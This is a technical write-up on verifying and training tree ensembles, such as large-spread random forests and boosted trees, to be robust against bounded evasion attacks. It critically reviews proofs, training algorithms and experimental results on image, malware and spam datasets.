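The number of columns in the L1 table grows with the value of the scaled budget, so a few more digits in the budget can make the table enormous. Calzavara and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method exists for the general L1 problem unless P = NP. Their proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target G.

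Each number s in the list gets a tree with one split on its own feature. The tree scores s if the feature's value is above s and 0 otherwise. With m numbers, every feature starts at 1/(m + 1), and both the L1 budget and the cut-off are G. To reach the cut-off, the attacker needs numbers that add up to at least G. The budget keeps their sum below G + 1, and the numbers are whole, so the attack succeeds only if they add up to exactly G.

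Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8, and every feature starts at 0.25. If G is 11, the attacker can cross the thresholds at 3 and 8 with a total change of just over 10.5, and the score reaches 11. If G is 12, the same attack still scores only 11, and crossing the thresholds at 5 and 8 takes a total change of more than 12.5. No subset adds up to 12, so the input is robust. No two of these trees share a feature, so the model is large-spread for every budget, but it is still hard to verify.

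Calzavara and colleagues state the same result for L2 and L0, but the L0 claim is doubtful. An L0 budget never needs to exceed the number of features, so the knapsack table has at most that many useful columns, and the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. The L0 proof also builds a tree of depth s for each number s. A ten-digit number would need a tree with at least a billion levels, so the construction does not run in polynomial time. This objection does not affect the L1 proof.

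### Measured times

Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 on the MNIST task of telling 2s from 6s, with an L∞ budget of 0.015 and limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image. SILVA took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and returned no result for 190 images. CARVE took 129 seconds on the large-spread forest, used 0.03 GB and returned a result for every image.

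A small number of hard images account for most of the gap. The test set has about 4,200 images, and SILVA settled all but 434 within a second each. If the 190 images it failed on each ran for the full minute, they took 11,400 of the 14,448 seconds. Raising the time limit to three minutes left 166 images unresolved, and raising it to ten minutes resolved none of those.

Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary boosted-tree models with the same numbers of trees and nodes as their large-spread models and verified 500 test inputs. One task was to tell T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The table gives the L∞ results.

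| Dataset | Budget k | SILVA, ordinary model (seconds) | CARVE-GBM, large-spread model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 172 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 290 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 3,448 | 4 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Webspam | 0.0004 | 216 | 5 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 989 | 4 |
| Webspam | 0.0008 | 2,142 | 4 |

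SILVA was faster than CARVE-GBM in one of the three MNIST comparisons and equally fast in the other two. The researchers have no clear explanation, except that particular instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy. Times in different rows aren't comparable because the models for different budgets differ in size.

For L0 and L1 attackers, CARVE-GBM was faster than mixed-integer programming in all 18 comparisons, by factors of roughly 9 to 450. The largest gap was for L0 attackers on Webspam, where CARVE-GBM took 2 seconds and mixed-integer programming took 902. Those 902 seconds amount to less than two seconds per input, whereas most inputs took more than ten seconds on the best ordinary Webspam model, so part of the difficulty with that model probably came from its size.

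In all these comparisons, CARVE and CARVE-GBM checked large-spread ensembles, the only kind they work on, while the older tools checked ordinary ones. The times therefore measure the combined gain from changing both the model and the verifier. They don't measure how SILVA would perform on a large-spread model, which might also be easier for it to check.

### Recent progress on ordinary ensembles

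The baselines date from 2016 and 2020, and work on ordinary ensembles has continued. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, which depended largely on the dataset and grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, though the models also differed in depth and number of trees.

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combined mixed-integer programming with a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints to analyse much larger ensembles, of up to 800 trees of depth 8. The largest of these can have more than 400,000 nodes, over 30 times as many as the forests in the MNIST comparison.

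But sensitivity analysis looks for any two inputs that differ only in a chosen set of features and get different predictions. For a bank's loan model, it might test whether changing only an applicant's recorded sex could ever change a decision. Robustness verification instead starts from one particular applicant, lets the attacker alter any feature, and limits the total size of the change. Calculating a robustness figure requires a separate verification for every test input the model classifies correctly.

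If an ensemble is insensitive to a set of features, an attacker who can alter only those features cannot flip any prediction. Finding that the ensemble is sensitive is much less informative, because a single pair of inputs can establish it and that pair may look nothing like real data. Varshney and colleagues therefore restrict the search to examples close to the dataset.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that divides the input space into regions and counts those where the prediction is sensitive, rather than giving only a yes-or-no answer. The count measures how widespread sensitivity is across possible inputs. It does not give the share of test inputs that are robust, because real inputs may be concentrated in a few of the regions.

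These advances suggest that better solvers could narrow the gap in verification times for ordinary ensembles. But Varshney and colleagues also prove that sensitivity verification is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1, so the worst case remains. A solver that quickly verifies one ensemble of 800 trees may still take too long on another of the same size, whereas the bound on CARVE's running time holds for every large-spread voting forest.

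## How thresholds are kept apart during training

CARVE and CARVE-GBM work only on large-spread ensembles, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Calzavara and colleagues considered three ways to train one. They could prune an ordinary forest until no two trees conflict, divide the features or training examples among the trees, or change the learning algorithm so that it avoids thresholds close to those already in use. For voting forests they chose pruning, because it works with the existing random forest in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and needs less data and fewer features than dividing them among the trees. They had to combine pruning with a step that moves thresholds. For boosted trees they later changed the learning algorithm instead.

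### Why pruning alone fails

Pruning means training many trees and keeping a set in which no two conflict. In the ordinary forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees conflicted, so pruning would have left a single tree. A larger forest would probably have had the same problem.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is NP-hard, so compatible trees can be hard to find even when the forest contains enough of them. Their proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all linked to one another. They turn each member of the network into a tree and, for each pair of unlinked members, add a feature that only those two members' trees use. Every threshold is 1, so two trees conflict exactly when their members are not linked.

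Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara all know one another, and Dan knows only Cara. The two missing links, Ann–Dan and Ben–Dan, each become a feature. Ann's tree uses the first, Ben's uses the second, Dan's uses both, and Cara's is a single leaf with no comparisons. The trees of Ann, Ben and Cara share no features, so they form a large-spread subset. A fast method for finding large-spread subsets would therefore also find groups of people who all know one another in any network, and no fast method for that is known. Because all the thresholds are equal, the argument holds for every budget.

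This result concerns the worst case. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge that training happens only once and that a rough method might find a good enough subset. The practical obstacle was that their forests contained no compatible trees.

### Moving thresholds in a trained forest

The training tool for voting forests, called LSE, therefore repairs conflicts as it selects trees. To build a large-spread forest of m trees, it works as follows:

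1. Train an ordinary random forest with several times m trees. In the experiments the surplus forest had two, four or six times as many trees as the final one.
2. Pick one tree at random to start the large-spread forest.
3. From the remaining trees, take the one with the fewest conflicting features. A feature counts once, however many of its thresholds conflict.
4. Go through the pairs of conflicting thresholds. For each pair, draw a random amount, subtract it from the lower threshold and add it to the higher one.
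5. Repeat step 4 until no conflicts remain or the number of passes reaches a limit. If conflicts remain at the limit, discard the new tree and go back to the forest as it was before.
6. Return to step 3 until the forest has m trees. If the surplus runs out first, training fails.

Step 4 may need several passes because moving a threshold away from one neighbour can bring it too close to another. Suppose the budget is 2, so thresholds must be more than 4 apart, and trees A and B split on dollar signs at 10 and 17. A new tree splits at 12, which is too close to tree A's threshold.

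| Step | Tree A | New tree | Tree B | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 12 | 17 | A and new tree |
| Move A and the new tree by 1.5 each | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | new tree and B |
| Move the new tree and B by 1.2 each | 8.5 | 12.3 | 18.2 | A and new tree |
| Move A and the new tree by 1 each | 7.5 | 13.3 | 18.2 | none |

The forest is now large-spread, but all three trees have changed. Tree A used to send emails with 8, 9 or 10 dollar signs left and now sends them right. The procedure changes only the thresholds, not the classes at the leaves, so those emails now get predictions that tree A learned from emails with more than 10 dollar signs.

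How much accuracy a tree loses depends on how many examples lie between the old threshold and the new one. If few emails have 8 to 10 dollar signs, the move has almost no effect, but if many do, the tree may misclassify a large share of them. The algorithm chooses how far to move each threshold at random, without using the training data. Step 3 also doesn't take each tree's accuracy into account.

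### Giving groups of trees separate features

Conflicts become harder to repair as the forest grows, because each new tree must keep its thresholds away from more existing ones. Calzavara and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical variant, which divides the features into non-overlapping groups, trains a smaller large-spread forest on each group, and merges the results. Trees from different groups can't conflict because they never use the same feature. A forest of 100 trees, for example, can be built from four forests of 25.

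The drawback is that each tree can use only some of the features. If two features that are informative only in combination, such as the number of links and the length of the message, fall into different groups, no tree can learn the combination. A group may also get few informative features, but each of its trees still has the same weight in the vote as any other tree.

### Forbidding thresholds in boosted trees

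For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a popular boosting library, to record the thresholds each tree uses. When the modified version builds a later tree, it skips any threshold that would violate the large-spread condition.

With a budget of 2, a first tree that splits on dollar signs at 10 rules out every threshold from 6 to 14 for later trees. If the second tree splits at 15, it also rules out 11 to 19, leaving only values below 6 and above 19. Eventually a feature may have no thresholds left that separate the classes, and later trees must split on other features. If this happens to enough features, training stops before the model reaches its intended size.

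Keeping thresholds apart during training usually harms each split less than moving them afterwards. LightGBM chooses the best split among those still allowed, then calculates the leaf scores from the examples that reach each leaf, so the scores match the thresholds. Later trees can also correct some of the errors that a poor split causes. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that this is probably why their boosted models lost less accuracy than the forests.

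With 101 trees each, large-spread boosted models were at least as accurate as large-spread forests in every case. But the two differ in how they combine trees as well as in how they space thresholds, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from forbidding thresholds.

Forbidding thresholds also has a weakness, because the thresholds in early trees are chosen without regard to later trees. Suppose that 7, 10 and 13 dollar signs are all useful thresholds and 10 is slightly better than the other two. Two trees could split at 7 and 13, which are 6 apart. But if the first tree splits at 10, then 7 and 13 are both too close to 10 to be allowed.

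### How many trees can use one feature

However the training algorithm separates the thresholds, a feature has room for only so many trees. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and m trees use it. Take one threshold from each tree and put them in order. Each of the m − 1 gaps between neighbours must be larger than 2k, and the gaps together can't exceed 1. So

(m − 1) · 2k < 1, which gives m < 1/(2k) + 1.

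| Budget k | Thresholds must differ by more than | Most trees that can use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 834 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.015 | 0.03 | 34 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 4 |

These are upper limits, because a tree that splits on the feature at several distant values takes up more of the feature's range and leaves less for the other trees.

Calzavara and colleagues used the largest budget in the table for L1 attackers on the image datasets, where they allowed models of up to 500 trees. If each of the 784 pixels can appear in at most four trees, the trees in a 500-tree model can use only about six pixels each on average. The practical limit is lower because many pixels at the edges are almost always blank.

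The limit is strictest for L0 attackers, since only one tree can use each feature. The size setting for the boosted trees in the experiments was at least 16 leaves, and a tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits. If every split used a different feature, 16 such trees would use 240 of the 254 features in Webspam. A tree that splits on the same feature more than once leaves more features for the other trees.

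The forest procedure does not keep thresholds within the feature's range, so repeated moves could push one below 0 or above 1. The forest would then satisfy the large-spread condition and appear to get around the limit, but that split would send every unaltered input the same way and so would not help classify them.

### Why skewed features leave less room

Webspam was the hardest of the four datasets to train on, although by this formula it should be easy. Its largest budget in the forest experiments was 0.0006, which would allow 834 trees to use a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

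Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to its skewed features, whose values are mostly at or near 0 and whose useful thresholds are therefore close together. If those thresholds lie in an interval of width w, the limit becomes

m < w/(2k) + 1.

Suppose almost all pages have a value below 0.01 for some feature. At a budget of 0.0006, at most nine trees can place a threshold below 0.01. A tenth tree would have to split above that, where nearly all the pages go left and the comparison gives little information about the class.

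A large budget has the same effect on features that aren't skewed. For a dataset of spam links on Twitter, Calzavara and colleagues set one budget at 1.5 standard deviations, so thresholds in different trees had to be more than three standard deviations apart. Only one tree can have thresholds within 1.5 standard deviations of a feature's mean, an interval that contains about 87% of the feature's values if its distribution is bell-shaped.

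### Training times and failures

Calzavara and colleagues timed the forest method with six feature groups, a surplus of six times the final number of trees and a limit of 500 passes. At the smallest budget for each dataset, training a forest of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 took at most 35 seconds. At the largest budget, it took 13 seconds on REWEMA, 113 on Fashion-MNIST, 137 on MNIST and 1,835 on Webspam.

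Training time on Webspam rose steeply with the number of trees. At the same budget and depth, 75 trees took 145 seconds, and 101 trees took nearly 13 times as long. Reducing the maximum depth of the 101 trees from 6 to 5 cut the time to 122 seconds.

The number of comparisons explains only part of this. In each pass, the program may compare every threshold with those in all the other trees, and it repeats the process for each tree it tries to add. Calzavara and colleagues put the worst-case running time at

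O(P · m³n²),

where P is the limit on passes, m is the number of trees and n is the number of nodes per tree. With P fixed, going from 75 to 101 trees multiplies this bound by about 2.4, and one more level of depth multiplies it by about 4. The much larger increases on Webspam suggest that the repairs needed many more passes, or that the program discarded more trees, as room on the important features ran out.

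Half an hour of training is reasonable for a model that CARVE can then check in seconds. The training program was a plain Python implementation, and Calzavara and colleagues point out that a better data structure for finding conflicts would speed it up. A more serious problem is that training can fail and return no forest. The timed runs used settings that had worked for every dataset and size. When Calzavara and colleagues later retrained the forests to compare them with boosted trees, they reused the best settings from the first paper, partly because they knew that training would succeed with them.

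### What the tuning parameters change

The forest method adds four settings to the usual ones for a random forest: the size of the surplus, the limit on passes, the range of the random moves and the number of feature groups. Calzavara and colleagues tried all 72 combinations of the values below for each of 24 cases (four datasets, two forest sizes and three budgets). They chose the combination with the best average of accuracy and robustness on a held-out fifth of the training data.

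| Setting | Values tried | Values chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 2, 4 or 6 times the final size | no clear pattern |
| Limit on passes | 100 or 500 | 100 for all 12 small forests, 500 for 10 of the 12 large ones |
| Range of moves | 0.5k to k, or k to 1.5k | the smaller moves in 18 of the 24 cases |
| Feature groups | 1 to 6 | a single group in 18 of the 24 cases |

The small forests had 25 trees and the large ones 101. Large forests have more conflicts, so they need more passes. For small forests, a lower limit was often better because it kept the thresholds closer to their original values.

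Dividing the features into groups seems to be worthwhile mainly when the trees would otherwise run out of room to space out their thresholds. All the small forests did best with a single group, in which every tree could use every feature. The large forests needed more than one group only at the largest budget on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and REWEMA, but they used five or six groups at every budget on Webspam.

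Calzavara and colleagues see no particular pattern in the range of moves. The preference for smaller moves fits the idea that a threshold should stay near the value the tree learned, but larger moves separate thresholds sooner. If two trees have the same threshold, one move from the larger range separates the two thresholds, while the smaller range requires two moves.

### Feature partitioning

An older design avoids conflicts by giving trees different features from the start. *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2021) presents this design as a defence against L0 attackers, who can change up to b features by any amount. The algorithm randomly divides the features into 2b + 1 groups of roughly equal size and trains one tree on each. Changing b features can affect at most b of these trees, so at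 least b + 1 of them, a majority, keep their original predictions.

A forest of 2b + 1 trees is small, so the algorithm repeats the procedure with new random groups. It keeps the trees from a round only if together they do better on the training data than always predicting the more common class. After r rounds, the forest has r(2b + 1) trees, and the attacker can affect at most rb of them.

Trees from different rounds can share features, so the finished forest is usually not large-spread, and its guarantee is weaker in one respect. In a large-spread forest of 101 trees that all agree, an L0 attacker has to change at least 51 features to change the prediction. A partitioned forest guarantees an unaffected majority only against b changes, however many trees it has. But sharing features lets each tree choose from more of them. With b = 3, each tree gets a seventh of the features, compared with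 about a hundredth if 101 trees had none in common.

Most of the trees are unaffected by the attack, but some of those may still be wrong. With b = 3 and 42 rounds, the forest has 294 trees, of which the attacker can affect at most 126. The forest is certain to withstand the attack if fewer than 21 trees were wrong beforehand, because fewer than half the votes can then be wrong.

Calzavara and colleagues compared the method with ordinary random forests and with the random subspace method, which trains each tree on a random subset of the features and lets the subsets overlap. Each forest had about 300 trees. The researchers tried every relevant attack, so the robustness figures are exact. The table gives results for Spambase and for a dataset of 569 breast tumours.

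| Dataset | Features the attacker can change | Feature partitioning | Random subspace | Ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 1 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.877 |
| Breast tumours | 2 | 0.851 | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| Breast tumours | 3 | 0.816 | 0.658 | 0.614 |
| Spambase | 1 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.766 |
| Spambase | 2 | 0.782 | 0.736 | 0.449 |

Partitioning made the most difference against the stronger attackers, but did no better than random subsets against an attacker who could change one feature. The tumour test set has only about 114 cases, so the difference between 0.851 and 0.842 is one case.

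The forests did best when the researchers trained them for a stronger attacker than the one they faced, but this made them less accurate when there was no attack. On Spambase, the partitioned forest for the two-feature attacker used nine groups of about six features each. Its accuracy without an attack was 0.866, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary forest.

A third dataset, with 178 wines and 13 features, has too few features to divide well. Robustness against three changes was 0.611 for the partitioned forest and zero for the ordinary one. But 73% of the wines belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have done better than both.

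### The weighted random forest

Yang and Chen took a milder approach in 2018. They let trees share features but made the training algorithm less likely to choose those that an attacker could exploit most easily. The method first trains an ordinary forest and measures how much each feature matters to an attacker. For a node n, the measure is

|p(left) − p(right)| × (share of training examples that reach n),

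where p is the proportion of malicious examples on each side. If half the training emails reach a node and it separates them into groups with 90% and 10% spam, the value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For each feature A, the method takes the highest value in each tree and averages over the trees to get d(A).

It then trains a second forest, in which it multiplies the score of each possible split on A by the weight

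w(A) = exp(−r · d(A)/c(A)).

c(A) is the cost of changing the feature, and r controls the strength of the penalty. With r = 1.5 and equal costs, a feature with d = 0.53 gets a weight of about 0.45, and one with d = 0.01 gets about 0.99. The first feature is more exposed, so it has to separate the classes more than twice as well as the second for the algorithm to choose it. Too strong a penalty is counterproductive because the trees concentrate their splits on other features, which become the weak points.

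The full method also groups trees that share many important features and, for each input, picks a few trees at random from each group to vote. On Spambase, it used five trees from each of ten groups.

Yang and Chen tested an attacker who learned by trial and error which features to change and then gave them values typical of harmless examples. On Spambase, an attacker who could change four features succeeded against the ordinary forest 64% of the time and against the new method 35% of the time. On network traffic from Kyoto University, with 14 features, the success rate with three changes fell from 95% to 55%. Without evasion, both models detected about the same share of malicious examples.

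The attack used to produce these figures changed features in a fixed order and could miss evasions that a full search would find. The guarantee is also weaker than that of a large-spread forest. If a feature appears in two groups and five trees from each group vote, changing that feature could affect ten votes. The weights make such overlaps less common but don't limit how close the thresholds can be.

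## Experiments on random forests

In the 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues compared large-spread forests with ordinary random forests of the same size on four classification tasks. At the largest budget for each task, spacing out the thresholds raised the robustness of 101-tree forests by 1 to 38 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by 0 to 10 points. Robustness rose most on the two image tasks, and accuracy fell most on the two security tasks.

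### The tasks and the forests

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirts or dresses | 13,866 | 784 | 50% / 50% |
| MNIST | handwritten 2s or 6s | 14,000 | 784 | 51% / 49% |
| REWEMA | malware or harmless files | 6,271 | 630 | 50% / 50% |
| Webspam | spam or legitimate web pages | 350,000 | 254 | 70% / 30% |

The researchers chose datasets with many features because large ensembles are most likely to be useful there. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the other 30%, with the same class balance in both parts. The test sets contain about 4,200 images for each image task, 1,900 files for REWEMA and 105,000 pages for Webspam.

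For each task, the researchers trained small forests of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 4, and large forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. They used scikit-learn for the ordinary forests. Both the ordinary and the large-spread forests predicted by majority vote. The researchers trained a separate large-spread forest for each attacker budget. An ordinary forest doesn't depend on the budget, so its accuracy is the same at all of them.

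The main tests used an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.015. On a grey scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.015 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to about four of the 255 steps between black and white. For Webspam, the budgets were 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0006.

CARVE gave exact robustness scores for the large-spread forests. The researchers used SILVA for the ordinary forests, with a one-second limit per input, so some of those scores are ranges.

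### Results against an L∞ attacker

The table gives the results for forests of 101 trees, with Webspam at its largest budget only.

| Dataset | Budget k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
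| MNIST | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The largest gain in robustness was on Fashion-MNIST. At a budget of 0.015, robustness rose from about 0.51 to 0.89, while accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.92. On MNIST, robustness rose from about 0.67 to 0.94, and both forests had an accuracy of 0.99. SILVA left about a tenth of the MNIST images unresolved, but even if all of those were robust, the ordinary forest's robustness would be only 0.72.

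Results were worse on the security tasks. On REWEMA at the same budget, robustness rose by 10 points and accuracy fell by 10. On Webspam, robustness rose by 1 point and accuracy fell by 9.

Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable and point out that the large-spread forests are still much more accurate than always guessing the most common class. That is a weak standard for a security filter. Without any attack, the error rate rose from 2% to 12% on REWEMA and from 6% to 15% on Webspam.

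On all three datasets for which the table lists several attack budgets, the large-spread forests' advantage over the ordinary forest grew with the budget, mostly because the ordinary forest did worse. When the budget tripled on Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary forest lost about 40 points of robustness, while the large-spread forests lost 4 because their spacing was widened to match the stronger attacker.

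On Fashion-MNIST, the loss of accuracy grew with the budget, from nothing to 4 points, as one would expect if wider spacing pushes thresholds further from their best positions. On REWEMA, most of the loss had already occurred at the smallest budget, where accuracy fell by 9 points and robustness rose by only 1. Someone who expected attacks of that size on REWEMA would do better to keep the ordinary forest.

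### Fewer fragile predictions, more plain errors

Robustness can stay almost the same even when a defence removes most of the openings for an attacker. The fragile share makes this visible. Since robustness equals accuracy minus the fragile share,

gain in robustness = fall in the fragile share − fall in accuracy.

The next table applies this to the 101-tree forests at the largest budget for each dataset. Where SILVA gave a range, the table uses the midpoint. It also lists a break-even attack rate, which is the share of inputs an attacker would have to target before the large-spread forest made fewer errors than the ordinary one.

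| Dataset | Fragile share, ordinary | Fragile share, large-spread | Fall in accuracy | Gain in robustness | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.38 | about 10% |
| MNIST | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | about 0% |
| REWEMA | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about 50% |
| Webspam | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 | about 90% |

By this measure, spacing worked on all four datasets. It cut the fragile share by more than three quarters on Webspam, and to zero on REWEMA when rounded to two decimal places.

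Of every 100 web pages, the ordinary forest classified 94 correctly, but an attacker could change the result for 13 of those. The large-spread forest classified 85 correctly, and an attacker could change the result for 3. The large-spread forest therefore had 10 fewer fragile pages but made 9 more mistakes without an attack, so the number of pages classified correctly even under attack rose from 81 to 82.

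The attack rate at which the two forests classify equally many inputs correctly follows from the same numbers. If an attacker targets a randomly chosen share q of the inputs and finds a successful change whenever one exists, a forest correctly classifies accuracy − q × (fragile share) of all inputs. For REWEMA, this is 0.98 − 0.20q for the ordinary forest and 0.88 for the large-spread forest, so they break even at q = 0.5. For Webspam, they break even at about q = 0.9. These rates are approximate because the scores are rounded.

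In practice, people who want to evade a malware detector control only the malicious files, which make up half of REWEMA. The researchers' robustness scores don't separate the classes, so they also count harmless files that someone could disguise as malware, which few attackers would want to do. If fragile files are equally common in both classes, nearly every malicious file would have to be an evasion attempt before the large-spread forest did better. If all the fragile files were malicious, attacks on half of the malicious files would be enough.

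This analysis weights every error equally. An organisation that loses far more from one successful attack than from one false alarm would accept a larger fall in accuracy.

### Small forests

The small forests show where the losses on the security tasks come from. The table gives their results at a budget of 0.015.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
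|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| REWEMA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With 25 trees, spacing did not reduce accuracy on REWEMA. The 10-point gap appeared because more and deeper trees raised the ordinary forest's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.98, while the large-spread forest stayed at 0.88. However, the ordinary forest's robustness at this budget fell from 0.83 to 0.78 as it grew, so its fragile share rose from 0.05 to 0.20. At a budget of 0.005, its robustness rose from 0.85 to 0.88.

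On Webspam at the largest budget, the large-spread forest did better with 25 trees (accuracy 0.89, robustness 0.85) than with 101 (0.85 and 0.82). Adding trees normally helps a forest, but here each extra tree had to keep its thresholds away from those of the other trees, on features whose useful thresholds are close together. The poor Webspam result is therefore partly due to the choice of forest size. Compared with the ordinary forest of 101 trees, the large-spread forest of 25 trees gained 4 points of robustness and lost 5 of accuracy, while the one of 101 trees gained 1 and lost 9.

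Equal sizes are a natural rule for an experiment, but someone choosing a model would tune the size of each kind separately.

### Which features the forests used, and other norms

Calzavara and colleagues explain the results on the security tasks by noting that large-spread forests tend to use features that are harder to attack, such as categorical ones on REWEMA. Their tests of the same forests against L2 and L1 attackers with the same budgets fit this explanation.

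| Dataset | Trees | Budget k | Accuracy | Robustness, L∞ | Robustness, L2 | Robustness, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 101 | 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MNIST | 101 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | 25 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| REWEMA | 101 | 0.015 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 101 | 0.0006 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.015 can shift each of the 630 features of a REWEMA file by up to 0.015, while an L1 attacker with the same budget can shift them by only 0.015 in total. The L∞ attacker should therefore flip many more files if the forest's important thresholds are within 0.015 of the files' feature values, but the scores against the two attackers are equal. This suggests that most of those thresholds are farther away.

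On MNIST the norm matters more, particularly for the small forest, because an attacker can combine slight changes to many pixels. The L1 attacker still flips about 4% of the images there. To overturn a unanimous vote of 25 trees, it would need to change at least 13 pixels with a total change of 0.015, or about 0.001 each. The images it flips therefore probably have close votes, or pixel values almost exactly at a threshold.

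The explanation that the trees switch to a different kind of feature applies to REWEMA and Webspam, but the two largest gains were on images, where every feature is a grey value. On images, the trees can only switch to other pixels or other thresholds, so these gains are better evidence that the spacing itself helps, or that spreading the trees over more pixels does.

The tests with L1 and L2 attackers also omit ordinary forests, because SILVA is exact only for L∞. Any change within an L1 budget is also within an L∞ budget of the same size, so a forest's L∞ score is a lower bound on its robustness against an L1 attacker. On REWEMA at 0.015, the ordinary forest's L1 robustness must therefore lie between 0.78, its L∞ score, and 0.98, its accuracy. The large-spread forest scored 0.88, so the ordinary forest could well be the more robust of the two. The same is true on Webspam, where the range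 is 0.81 to 0.94 and the large-spread forest scored 0.83. The experiment therefore doesn't show that spacing helps forests against L1 or L2 attackers, even though the theoretical case for it is strongest when the total change is limited.

### One split, uneven tuning

The scores come from a single division of each dataset into training and test data. The training method is partly random, so the scores could vary between repeated runs, but the researchers do not report by how much.

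Sampling error from the choice of test inputs is a minor problem. It would move a score of 0.9 by about 1 point in either direction with 4,200 test images, and by about 1.5 points with 1,900 files. The gains of 10 points or more are far larger than that, but the gains of 1 and 2 points on REWEMA at the smaller budgets are not.

For their 2024 comparison with boosted models, Calzavara and colleagues retrained the 101-tree large-spread forests on three of the datasets, with the same settings. Of 27 robustness scores, 26 matched the earlier ones to two decimal places. Independent random runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the retraining probably used the same random seeds. It confirms that the results can be reproduced, but it doesn't show how much they would vary with different seeds.

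An earlier version of the 2023 experiment, on the two image datasets and REWEMA, gives a better idea of the variation. The ordinary forests scored the same in both versions, but in the earlier one the researchers chose the settings of the large-spread forests by their accuracy on the test set. In the final version they used the search over 72 combinations described above, which also rewarded robustness.

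| 101 trees, k = 0.015 | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread, earlier version | Robustness, large-spread, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.50–0.52 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.62–0.72 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

In all 18 cases in the earlier version, the final forests were at least as robust as before, with gains of up to 7 points, and accuracy changed by at most 1 point. Random variation would probably have lowered some of the scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from tuning. The improvement is small compared with the total gain on the image tasks, but accounts for 4 of the 10 points gained on REWEMA.

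The ordinary forests were not tuned with a comparable search, although some of their settings also affect robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, the small ordinary forest was about 9 points more robust than the large one at the largest budget. A search over depth, number of trees and minimum leaf size that rewarded robustness might have narrowed the gap with the defended forests, but closing it would have required a gain of nearly 40 points.

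More generally, Cazzaro (2024), one of the researchers, warned in the talk *Efficient and Principled Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* that a tiny difference between two test sets can produce quite different robustness values. Suppose a tree splits a feature at 0.1 and the attacker's budget is 0.015. The attacker can push an input at 0.114 across the split, but not one at 0.116. If many inputs lie just outside the attacker's reach, slightly different data could give a much lower score. Cazzaro recommends a stricter measure called resilience, which requires the model to be robust on the test input and also to keep its prediction under attack for every nearby input that could have been sampled in its place. The forest experiment doesn't measure resilience. It also tests each large-spread forest only at the budget it was trained for, so it doesn't show how quickly robustness falls when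 an attacker slightly exceeds that budget.

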